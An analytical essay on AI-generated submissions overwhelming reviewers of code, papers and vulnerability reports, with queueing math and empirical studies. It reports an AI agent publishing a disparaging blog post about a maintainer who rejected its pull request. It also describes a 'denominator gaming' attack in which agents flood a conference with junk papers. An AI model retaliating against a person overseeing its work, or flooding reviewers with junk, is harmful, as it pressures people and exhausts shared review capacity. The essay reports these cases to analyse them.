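# Protecting Human Review Attention from Cheap AI-Generated Submissions

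## Who reviews submissions from strangers, and what AI changed

Many institutions accept work from strangers and ask someone to read it. Open source software projects take code changes from anyone with an account. Academic conferences take papers from anyone who follows the formatting rules. Software makers invite outsiders to report security flaws, and regulators invite the public to comment on a rule before it takes effect. All of them depend on review attention, which is the hours competent people have to read and check what arrives.

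For a long time, reviewers could keep up with submissions from strangers because producing something that deserved a second look took the sender hours or weeks. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, with little or no human involvement) can now write a plausible code change in seconds or minutes and submit it before anyone has looked at it. Checking that change is still slow and still requires an expert.

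### Four kinds of submission

Anyone may read, copy and modify the code of open source software. An outsider who wants to fix a fault copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the hosting site shows line by line against the existing code. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes into the project, reads it, often runs it, perhaps asks for revisions, and then merges or closes it. Much of this happens on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* said that contributors usually want to help a project they care about, to learn, to be visible or to advance their careers. Most maintainers are volunteers, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

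When a pull request is merged, the contributor gets credit in the project's history and a fix in a program they may use every day, while the maintainer gets more code to look after, possibly for years. No one can force a maintainer to read a pull request, and GitHub lets a project accept pull requests only from existing collaborators or turn them off.

Research papers go through peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge the work before a venue publishes it. The leading machine learning venues are mostly conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). For its 2026 round, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. More senior researchers, called area chairs, oversaw them. Reviewers generally work unpaid. Many are also authors, since ICLR requires authors to review according to how many papers they submit.

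Authors want to publish partly because readers pay attention to published work and partly because institutions do. In explaining their policies, the ICLR 2027 chairs noted that publication helps decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing time. They asked reviewers to judge both correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance, which they called entirely subjective.

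A researcher can decline an invitation to review, and a venue can "desk-reject" a paper, meaning reject it without full review. Editors have usually done this because a paper was out of scope, broke a rule or was plainly weak. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, described a newer reason. A journal rejected his group's manuscript without review because it was receiving more submissions than it could review. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

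A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, ideally with the steps that reproduce it. Professional security researchers, students and hobbyists send these reports. Some want the money that bug bounty programmes pay for genuine flaws, and others want credit, such as their name beside an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. At large companies, salaried security engineers usually read the reports, but at open source projects a volunteer who also reviews the pull requests often reads them.

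The reader has to work out whether the flaw exists, ask the sender about anything unclear, and develop a fix, often with the sender. A project can ignore a report, but this is riskier than ignoring a pull request because a real flaw remains open to attack whether or not anyone reads the report.

Comments on regulations work differently. An agency publishes a proposed rule, opens a comment docket (the public file of responses) and sets a deadline. Comments come from companies that the rule would bind, trade associations, charities, academics and private citizens, some of them using a campaign's form letter. Civil servants read the comments as part of their salaried jobs. A maintainer can merge a contributor's code, but the most a commenter can hope for is that the agency changes the rule or explains in writing why it did not. US law requires agencies to consider the relevant comments they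 receive, so they cannot simply stop reading.

### Effort as an accidental filter

The effort of writing a submission worked as a safeguard, though none of these institutions designed it as one. GitHub described how, when open source projects ran on mailing lists, a would-be contributor had to subscribe, read along for a while, learn the project's habits, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. Maintainers still received bad changes, but most came from people who had engaged with the project.

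The effort of preparing a submission seems to have helped reviewers in three ways. Someone facing a week of work had reason to ask first whether the result stood a chance, which kept many weak ideas from reaching reviewers. The work also taught the sender something, so they could usually answer a reviewer's questions. And a careful, well-formatted submission was some evidence of a careful author, so reviewers could tell a little from its appearance before reading the substance.

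The filter also kept out people who had something to offer but lacked the time, confidence or knowledge of the project, so many projects worked to lower the barrier. Pull requests and labels that point newcomers to easy first tasks both served this purpose. The filter was also never complete. Well before generative AI, the Mozilla and GNOME projects had formal systems for sorting bug reports, and maintainers complained about waves of reports from automated code scanners.

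GitHub's title refers to a similar, earlier episode on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. Each September a batch of new university students joined, and the regulars taught them the customs. Around 1993, commercial internet providers began to connect the general public, and newcomers arrived all year round. Users called it the September that never ended. The comparison fits the volume of arrivals better than it fits what they learn, because a Usenet newcomer usually picked up the customs eventually, whereas a person who has an agent write and send a pull request may never look at the project.

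There is some direct evidence that people are submitting work they do not understand. The ICLR chairs wrote that AI systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who do not know the related work and cannot verify the paper's main claims. An editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invited authors to discuss ten submissions, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. Those ten were already heading for desk rejection, so the result cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among authors in general. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of shared software, told Axios that many people who send vulnerability reports now lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions.

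Rejecting an agent's submission can also create more work for the maintainer. In one unusual incident, Scott Shambaugh, who maintains Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language, rejected an agent's submission because the project did not accept work from agents. The agent then reportedly published a blog post disparaging him, and apologised the next day.

### How much arrives

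Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GitHub's yearly statistical report, *Octoverse* (2025), put the monthly figure for 2025 at 43.2 million. The next edition counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to the end of September 2026, an average of about 108 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

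According to the same edition, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026. By September the share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests in one month, roughly six times the March number. These figures suggest totals of around 108 million pull requests in March and under 275 million in September, so pull requests without an agent's first draft also rose, from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million. GitHub linked the acceleration to better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, without attributing it to any one of them.

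These figures measure activity, not review burden. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where colleagues review one another's work or nobody does, and personal projects, where developers can merge their own changes. Counts of merged pull requests also leave out those that a maintainer read and rejected, which account for much of the wasted effort. The rise from 25 million to over 90 million therefore shows that code changes have become much easier to produce, but the increase in what a given project's maintainers have to read could be far lower or far higher than 3.6 times.

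Conference figures measure the reviewing burden more directly, because every paper that passes the first checks needs several readers. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, with about four reviews per paper, and accepted 5,355 (27.4%). According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*, each reviewer had an average of five papers to read in two weeks, a load that a senior programme chair called much higher than in the past. ICML, another large machine learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

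Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 in a social media post. If that is right, submissions tripled in a year. AI explains only part of the longer trend. The ICLR chairs pointed out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a substantive role in research, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts may run short of qualified reviewers even without AI.

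Robinson told Axios that each vulnerability report takes an estimated two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, which no one has budgeted for. He also estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. At those rates, a popular project needed 4 to 24 hours a week, which is already a lot for volunteers. Some projects now receive hundreds of reports at once. By Robinson's estimate, a batch of one hundred would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty full working weeks.

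These are one expert's estimates, and a maintainer can surely dismiss some reports in minutes. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed his bug bounty after a run of worthless reports, some of which took a long time to disprove.

### Good faith and good work

GitHub holds that most contributors act in good faith, and the evidence does not support the view that the new submissions are mostly junk from people who do not care. The company has a commercial reason to be generous, since it sells AI coding tools and launched another at its developer conference in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*. Still, a person who sends a poor pull request in the hope of helping is not a spammer, and the motives GitHub describes are ordinary and long predate AI.

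Many AI-assisted submissions are good. The security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet relies on. Axios reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, since surpassed by newer models, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open source libraries during initial testing. Newcomers also submit good papers. At ICLR 2026, papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, even among those that reached full review. The ICLR chairs wrote that many of the newcomers' papers clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material, but that many others were excellent.

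The word "slop" is therefore best kept for low-value AI-generated material that looks competent. Correct work produced with AI's help is not slop, even when there is too much of it to read. Telling the two apart takes time, which a reviewer with a full queue is already short of.

### The main protective measures

Reviewers and their institutions have five main ways to protect reviewers' time. A rate limit caps how many submissions one party may make in a period or have open at once, as GitHub's new pull request limits do. A venue can also charge a fee, which it keeps whatever the outcome, or a deposit, which it returns if the submission meets a stated standard. With a reputation gate, the venue uses the submitter's record, or the word of someone who vouches for them, to decide whether a submission gets in or how high it ranks. Under an evidence requirement, the submitter must supply something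 quick to check, such as a working demonstration of a security flaw, before a person begins a full review. With AI triage, software sorts submissions by how much human attention each should get.

Any of these can cause a false rejection, turning away a submission that full review would have accepted. GitHub acknowledged that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it left its own controls optional.

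## Review attention as a limited shared resource

In a 1971 essay on how organisations should cope with abundant information, Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits, since whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is. Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes the essay at length.

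Two more of Simon's points apply to submissions. The first is that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The second, which *Information and Attention* reports that Simon italicised, is that a new department or computer system saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI reviewer that writes a page about every report fails this test if a person then has to read both.

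### What counts as review attention

An institution can measure its review attention in hours per week or per review round. Only hours from people who can judge the work count, and even these reviewers differ in how much they find in an hour.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, define reviewer capacity as time and expertise together. It is more useful to keep the two apart, as Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, do in a mathematical model of people checking AI output. Their model has one quantity for the hours a team can supply and another, κ, for verification skill. The chance that an error remains undetected after r hours of review is

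p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance before anyone looks and p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks. Suppose p₀ is 40% and p∞ is 5%. A reviewer with κ = 1 brings the chance down to about 10% in two hours, and one with κ = 2 gets there in one hour. Training can raise κ, but a project gets more hours only from more people or more of their time.

Even a correct submission takes time to check, and a fifth accurate report of the same bug takes up a maintainer's time while adding almost nothing. On the Linux kernel's security mailing list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Baltes and colleagues report that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said this had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

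More computing power does not add review hours, though it can reduce the hours each submission needs. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models academic journals, with instantaneous AI checks and people as the bottleneck. In the model, software that takes over routine checks lowers the human time needed per paper, but the total human time available stays fixed during the months when submissions surge. As long as a person must check or approve some part of every submission, the total human time needed still grows with the number of submissions.

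### What happens as arrivals approach capacity

A team that has 20 hours a week for vulnerability reports and spends an average of two hours on each can handle 10 reports a week. Delays become serious well before submissions reach that rate, because reports arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others.

The simplest standard queueing model treats the team as a single server that takes reports in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The time each one takes is also random: most are quicker than average and a few are much slower. If μ is the number of reports the team can handle per week and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from arrival to answer is

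T = 1/(μ − λ)

so long as λ is smaller than μ. For this team:

| Reports arriving per week | Share of hours in use | Average time to an answer | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 20 | over capacity | grows without limit | grows by 10 a week |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5, a rise of less than a fifth, quadruples the wait. At 20 arrivals, the wait has no stable average. After ten weeks the team has about 100 unanswered reports, which would take another ten weeks to clear even if no more came in.

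Bichler and Gopal use the same formula for journals, describing it as a tractable way to represent congestion, not a literal account of an editorial office. Real waits can be longer than it predicts. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, in which the average wait before review starts is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how much review times vary. The simpler formula assumes c² = 1. If a few very long reviews raise c² to 3, the average wait for a team that receives 8 reports a week doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 weeks, even though the average review still takes two hours.

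An overloaded team can also speed up by checking less. To answer 20 reports a week with an average delay of half a week, it would need capacity for 22, which leaves about 55 minutes for each. For the reviewer with κ = 1, the chance that an error remains would rise from about 10% to 19%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking less is the rational response. When other tasks are waiting, every extra minute spent on one delays the rest, so reviewers let more low-risk work through unchecked and also spend less time on riskier work. Some of the errors they miss need repairs later, which take up the same people's time.

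This loss is easy to overlook because the queue looks healthy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-stakes fields, recommends that institutions cap total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and leave the excess submissions visibly waiting. The cap doesn't add review time, but it forces someone to decide openly which submissions wait. Without it, each reviewer would quietly decide how much to skip.

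Conferences have deadlines, so overload seldom creates a queue. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, received 30,709 submissions in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates the reviewing at about 184,000 hours, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. On those assumptions, each additional paper adds six hours of work before a fixed date, so organisers must give each reviewer more papers or recruit less experienced reviewers.

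Either choice can attract still more submissions. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who have a private sense of how good their paper is. Those with weak papers often hold back from a top journal because they expect a rejection. When reviewers are overstretched, their judgments become noisier, so weak papers have a better chance and more authors submit them, which adds to the reviewers' load. The model shows that this loop follows if accuracy falls as load rises, but it does not measure how strong the loop is in practice.

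### The cost of each real finding

The queue formula does not account for what the reports contain. The review time needed to find one real vulnerability is the hours per report divided by the valid rate, which is the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability. At two hours per report and a valid rate of 15%, each real vulnerability takes about 13 hours of review. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that curl's valid rate had fallen to roughly 5% by July 2025. At 5%, each real vulnerability takes 40 hours, so the team with 20 hours a week would confirm one every two weeks.

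This calculation assumes that a worthless report takes as long to review as a real one. If reviewers could dismiss worthless reports in half an hour, each real finding would take about 5 hours of review when 15% of reports are real, and 11.5 hours when 5% are. Quick dismissal therefore saves a lot of time, and how quickly reviewers can dismiss a report depends partly on the evidence the sender had to include.

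The team can be overloaded even when most reports are valid. If all 20 weekly reports were real, each finding would take only two hours of review, but the backlog would still grow by 10 reports a week.

### Is review attention a commons?

Baltes and colleagues argue that slop in software development creates a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the gain, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

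Hardin's full argument needs four premises when applied to review: reviewers' time is a limited resource that many people share, submitters gain from each submission, other people bear the burden, and nobody can keep submitters out. Baltes and colleagues assert the first three but not the fourth, which comes from his example of an open pasture. Several of their proposals assume that submitters can be kept out.

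Review time is limited, and an hour spent on one submission is not available for another. The number of organizations sharing the same reviewers varies. A software company's security engineers read the company's own reports, whereas competing journals draw on much the same pool of unpaid researchers. Bergstrom and Gross point out that a journal that sends out a doubtful paper for review gets the full benefit of the reviewers' opinions but shares the resulting loss of goodwill with other journals. They conclude that journals reject papers without review less often than would be best for all of them together.

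Review attention can also recover from overuse faster than a pasture does. An overgrazed field has less grass the following year, but a maintainer with 20 hours this week may well have 20 hours next week. Lasting damage comes when reviewers leave. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which reviewers offer time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, so they offer less as the work sent to them gets worse. The paper cites industry data from one large submission system, where researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, so the number of acceptances may have stayed level or even risen. The data therefore show a shortage of reviewers relative to demand, which is weaker evidence of lasting damage than a shrinking supply would be.

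The second premise, that submitters gain, holds for anyone who wants a bounty, a publication or a contribution record that looks active. Some also gain from the review itself. Baltes and colleagues quote a reviewer who complained that colleagues who submit unchecked AI code are "literally just using you to do their job". The quotation comes from their earlier analysis of 1,154 posts in online discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop". Because the discussions were selected for that phrase, the posts can show what people complain about but not how common the problem is.

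Unlike an extra cow in the grazing comparison, which does nothing for the other herders, a submission can benefit other people. A good bug fix, for example, helps everyone who uses the program. The comparison therefore fits slop much better than valid work. When submissions are valid, an institution that simply cuts their number may lose more in benefits than it saves in review attention.

The third premise is the strongest. Unpaid checking of a stranger's work is a clear example of what economists call an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Peer review is a partial exception because many authors return some of the hours they use by reviewing other people's work.

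The analogy mostly fails on exclusion. An open source project can close its pull requests to outsiders, a journal can desk-reject submissions, and a company can end its bounty, though these choices may have drawbacks. A US regulator has far less freedom to exclude, because the law requires it to consider relevant comments. Comment dockets are therefore closer to Hardin's open pasture than open source projects are, even though nearly all the recent discussion of a "commons" concerns software and science.

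Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) replied to Hardin with real cases of communities that had sustained shared resources through rules they made themselves, without privatizing the resource or handing it to a central authority. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) summarizes her conditions as internal governance and some policing of the boundary, so that not just anyone can come in and do as they like.

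Baltes and colleagues turn Ostrom's eight design principles into proposals for software projects. Contributors and reviewers would agree on the rules together, and team leads would adapt them to the risk of each change. The boundary rule would specify what a submission must contain rather than who may submit. Maintainers would return an incomplete submission at first, and limit or revoke a contributor's rights only after repeated violations. Contributors could appeal to a designated person.

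How far Ostrom's answer applies here is uncertain. Graduated penalties work on people who expect to come back and who care what the group thinks of them. Someone whose agent sends one pull request to each of a thousand projects may not notice a penalty from any of them. Her work still refutes the idea that people who share a resource must ruin it, and it gives projects a reason to write rules before they refuse outside submissions.

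Whitley (2018), in *Fish stocks, grazing land, and reviewers*, accepted that academic journals had a serious shortage of reviewers but objected to describing it as a commons problem. He thought people who used the metaphor overlooked key assumptions and were distracted from parts of the problem that were easier to solve. Supply is one such part because, unlike the land in Hardin's pasture, it can be increased, for example by an employer giving its developers paid time to review.

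### Why effort no longer identifies good work

Limited attention would matter less if reviewers could quickly tell which submissions deserved it. Before AI, the effort behind a submission gave them some indication. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why. An action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for capable people than for others. It must be easy enough that capable people find it worthwhile and hard enough that the rest do not.

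Suppose acceptance is worth ten hours of work to any author. A capable author needs six hours to prepare a convincing submission, and a weak one needs fifteen. Only the capable author finds this worthwhile, so a convincing submission is good evidence that its author is capable. Now suppose AI cuts the preparation to one hour for the capable author and two for the weak one. The capable author is still faster, but both now find it worthwhile, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart by how the submission looks.

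Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job and used click data to estimate the time spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 price cut, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After language models became widely used, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be completed. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

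They then used data from before language models to simulate hiring if proposals carried no information. Employers hired applicants in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. No one has observed these effects directly. Employers as a group were about as well off in the simulation because wages fell, but maintainers who merge weaker pull requests get no such compensation.

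Unlike a proposal, which is only a promise of work, a paper or pull request is the work itself, so a reviewer who reads far enough can judge it directly. The lost signal therefore causes harm earlier, when someone decides what to read and how closely. Achim cites some evidence of this in science from Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who found that more sophisticated writing was associated with better publication prospects in papers written without AI but worse prospects in AI-assisted papers.

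An editor could demand more ambitious work, which weak authors would find harder to imitate, but Achim's model shows the limit of that strategy. As papers become easier to produce, the work has to be more ambitious to keep weak authors away, and reviewers have to check all of it. Eventually, the checking exceeds any fixed amount of reviewer time. When the model's editor can observe quality directly, easier production does no such harm. The damage in this model therefore comes from being unable to tell good work from bad, and would occur even without a flood of papers.

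### Denominator gaming

A flood of worthless papers could also affect which other papers are accepted. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, describe an attack they call "Agentic Conference Denominator Gaming". Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions. If it receives four papers, it accepts one. If an attacker uses AI agents to add eight poor papers, it receives twelve and accepts three. Reviewers reject all eight, so the three places go to papers from the original four, whose acceptance rate rises from 25% to 75%. The attacker submits the eight only to improve the chances of a paper they had placed among the original four.

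If a conference has a target acceptance rate of α and receives N_a junk papers and N_h genuine ones, the acceptance rate for the genuine papers becomes α(1 + N_a/N_h). This assumes that the conference keeps its overall acceptance rate at α regardless of what is submitted, and that reviewers reject practically all the junk.

Shan and colleagues assume that a conference accepts a steady share of its submissions. They cite NeurIPS, where the acceptance rate averaged 25.5% between 2021 and 2025, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. But the mix of good and bad papers may have changed little over those years, so the steady rate does not show what a programme committee would do with thousands of obviously poor ones. Rates can also change. Shan and colleagues put ICLR's average for the same years at 31.2%, and its rate for 2026 was 27.4%, a large drop if both figures count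 submissions in the same way. Bergstrom and Gross make the opposite assumption, that a journal has a fixed number of places. Under that assumption, junk submissions gain the attacker nothing, so Shan and colleagues recommend that conferences commit in advance to a range for the number of papers they will accept.

In a small experiment, they had an existing AI system write one paper and a second agent register on OpenReview, a widely used submission site, and submit it. They then withdrew the submission. The test shows that agents can carry out these steps, but not that a flood of submissions would get past the organisers or raise anyone's chances. They report no actual attack.

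The attack also looks like poor value at a large conference. With 20,000 genuine papers, raising their acceptance rate from 25% to 30% would take 4,000 junk papers, which would cost about $13,000 at the figure Shan and colleagues cite of just over $3 each. The benefit would be spread across all 20,000 genuine papers, so an attacker with five average ones could expect an extra 0.25 acceptances, though papers just below the acceptance line would gain more. Reviewers would spend 24,000 hours on the junk, at six hours per paper. The more realistic worry is that many people will submit weak papers in good faith and the conference, by keeping to its usual acceptance rate, will unintentionally lower its standard.

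### Four losses

Overload and the measures against it can each cause four kinds of loss:

- Wasted review is time that people spend on submissions that did not deserve it.
- Delay is the time that a worthwhile submission waits for an answer.
- False rejection turns away a submission that full review would have accepted.
- False acceptance lets through a submission that full review would have rejected.

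Full review is an imperfect standard. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, NeurIPS gave a sample of its papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, and both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. We can't tell from these experiments which committee was right, but many of the decisions must have been wrong by any consistent standard, and the 2014 experiment took place long before AI could write a paper. Wasted review is also hard to measure. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of reviewing hours at NeurIPS in 2026 went to papers that the conference rejected. Some of that time was useful, because reviewers had to read the papers to decide which to reject, and authors could use the comments to improve them.

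Reducing one of these losses increases another. Suppose the team with 20 hours a week receives 20 reports a week, of which 15%, or three, are real. If it spends two hours on each report in order of arrival, it rejects nothing unread, but its delays grow every week. If it spends 55 minutes on each, it keeps up but wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects more reports. If it picks eight at random and discards the other twelve, the average wait falls to half a week, but it discards an average of 1.8 real findings a week and still spends 13.6 of its 16 review hours on worthless reports. A measure that chooses the eight better than chance would reduce both losses, provided that choosing them takes less time than it saves.

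## Worthless submissions and valid ones: two kinds of overload

Choosing those eight reports well helps a great deal when only three of the twenty are real, but if all twenty are real, the team still has to leave twelve real flaws for later, whichever eight it chooses.

A review queue may never get shorter because most submissions are worthless, or because most are sound and there are too few people to act on them. People often confuse these problems because the queue looks the same in both cases. Filtering addresses the first problem but removes little in the second.

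Simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a team receives n reports a week and spends c hours checking each one. Each valid report takes a further a hours, because someone has to write a fix, find out which versions have the flaw and tell users about it. If v is the valid rate, the hours of work per week are

n(c + va)

Assume that 20 reports arrive, each takes two hours to check, and each valid one takes six more hours to deal with. If 5% are valid, the work takes 46 hours, and a perfect filter that needed no human time would leave one report and eight hours of work. If 80% are valid, the work takes 136 hours, and the same filter would reduce it only to 128.

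Other remedies also depend on the valid rate. Recruiting reviewers makes sense when most reports are real, because the new people spend their time fixing flaws, but when 19 in 20 reports are worthless, they spend most of it disproving them. If this team refused outside reports for a week, it would miss one real finding at a valid rate of 5% and sixteen at 80%. Ending a cash reward may deter people who send in guesses, but it doesn't help anyone fix the real flaws that others keep reporting.

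A team can't always identify which kind of overload it has from the valid rate alone. A report may describe a real fault in the code but wrongly claim that an attacker could exploit it. The security team counts that report as invalid, but someone still has to fix the fault. A team with a low valid rate can therefore still have a lot of real work to do, as happened at curl in late 2026.

### What pull requests show

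Two studies have looked for signs of overload in the records of open source projects. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding accounts marked as bots. The pull requests came from 294 popular projects listed in a directory that points newcomers to easy first tasks. They wanted to compare 2025 with what would have happened if AI-assisted contributions had not surged that year, which nobody can observe.

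They used Bayesian structural time series, a method that estimates the missing comparison from past data. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 to capture the usual level and its weekly variation, then ran it forward through 2025 to produce a counterfactual, the values expected if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the counterfactual.

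| Contributors | Pull requests per week, against the counterfactual | Share merged, against the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% |

One-time contributors are people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue (a bug report or request). The 18.18% fall is relative and equals about nine percentage points, which implies that maintainers merged roughly 40% of these pull requests when the model would have predicted about half.

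The 2025 increase in pull requests estimated by Afroz and colleagues looks more like regular contributors producing more, most of it acceptable, than like strangers sending junk. This is milder than the flood of low-quality contributions and "ecosystem-wide structural crisis" they describe. Recurring contributors sent 497 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. One project, Kibana, a data dashboard from Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase about a third as large as the whole estimated excess. Volume also rose by more than the merge rate fell, so maintainers merged nearly 6% more pull requests than the counterfactual implies.

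The fall for one-time contributors is large, but they sent only about one in eighteen of the pull requests. By a rough calculation from the published figures, their unmerged pull requests rose by about 50 a week across all 294 projects, or on average one more per project every five or six weeks. That average could hide much larger increases at a few projects.

The method also can't show that AI caused any of this. Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI and had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI. They chose the start of 2025 because maintainers' complaints converged that year. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as growth in GitHub's membership, would appear in the same gap. A lower merge rate may mean that newcomers' work got worse, or that tired and suspicious maintainers rejected more of it, including some good work.

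As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, when the method should find no effect. It found no significant effect for pull requests but did find one for issues, so their results on issues are much less reliable. The merge-rate estimates also don't fit together well. The mix of recurring and one-time contributors hardly changed, so if the rate fell by 3.45% for the first group and 18.18% for the second, it should have fallen by more than the estimated 1.06% overall. The model projects each series separately, so the estimates need not add up, but the mismatch is a reason to trust their direction more than their exact size.

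*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) uses maintainers' own judgments to identify slop. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". Maintainers often rename a pull request this way when they reject it. The researchers found 1,959 matches, checked them by hand, and kept 1,786, which were opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

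Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any of these pull requests. Two repositories received about 42% of them: transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for command-line tools, had 291. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five. The monthly count was 13 in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and it stayed near that level in June and July. Maintainers merged only 11 of the pull requests and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours.

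These counts are almost certainly too low. The search misses bad pull requests that maintainers close without comment, and it misses projects that use a different word. Seven pull requests also disappeared from GitHub between the data collection and the manual analysis. Finally, maintainers don't label slop that they merge without recognising it.

Maintainers can also mislabel human work as AI-generated. In 117 cases, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the work looked AI-generated, and some of those contributors may have been inexperienced people writing their own code. Part of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop".

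Raskin and colleagues say that their results confirm those of Afroz and colleagues. Both studies find that things got worse from 2025, but they measure different things over mostly different periods. In the 10,000 repositories that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers labelled fewer than 200 pull requests from 2025 as slop. Afroz and colleagues estimate that just 294 projects received about 27,000 extra pull requests that year, so labelled slop can't account for the extra volume. The comparison also suggests that maintainers leave much of the slop unlabelled. One-time contributors had about 2,700 more unmerged pull requests than expected in those 294 projects, and if even a tenth of those were slop, that is more than maintainers labelled in all 10,000 repositories.

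Together, the studies suggest that worthless pull requests were a severe problem for a small number of projects and a mild one for most, at least until mid-2026. Maintainers still prefer to filter submissions. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open source practitioners which of 11 measures they would probably adopt, 73% chose stricter automated checks and 71% chose closing suspicious submissions without review. Sharing the sorting work among more people came last, at 34%. The preference for filters is understandable, since they take little effort and volunteers are scarce, but it leaves projects poorly prepared for a large number of good submissions.

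### curl's worthless reports, 2019 to 2025

curl has had that kind of flood, after an earlier one of worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and current leader, publishes detailed figures on his blog. curl started its bug bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg recalled that somewhat more than 15% of reports in earlier years were real vulnerabilities.

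In an earlier count of 477 reports up to late 2024, about 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described no fault at all. So even before AI changed much, most reports were worthless. The team could cope because a typical bad report took only a few minutes to dismiss, though long, well-written ones took more time.

AI made reports of that kind common, and by July 2025 the share of valid reports for the year had fallen to about 5%. Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as AI slop and suspected that AI had misled the senders of many others. About two reports arrived each week, and Stenberg wrote that each one occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, for a team in which some people might have three hours a week for curl. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he noted that the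 rate had reached three or four a week by September.

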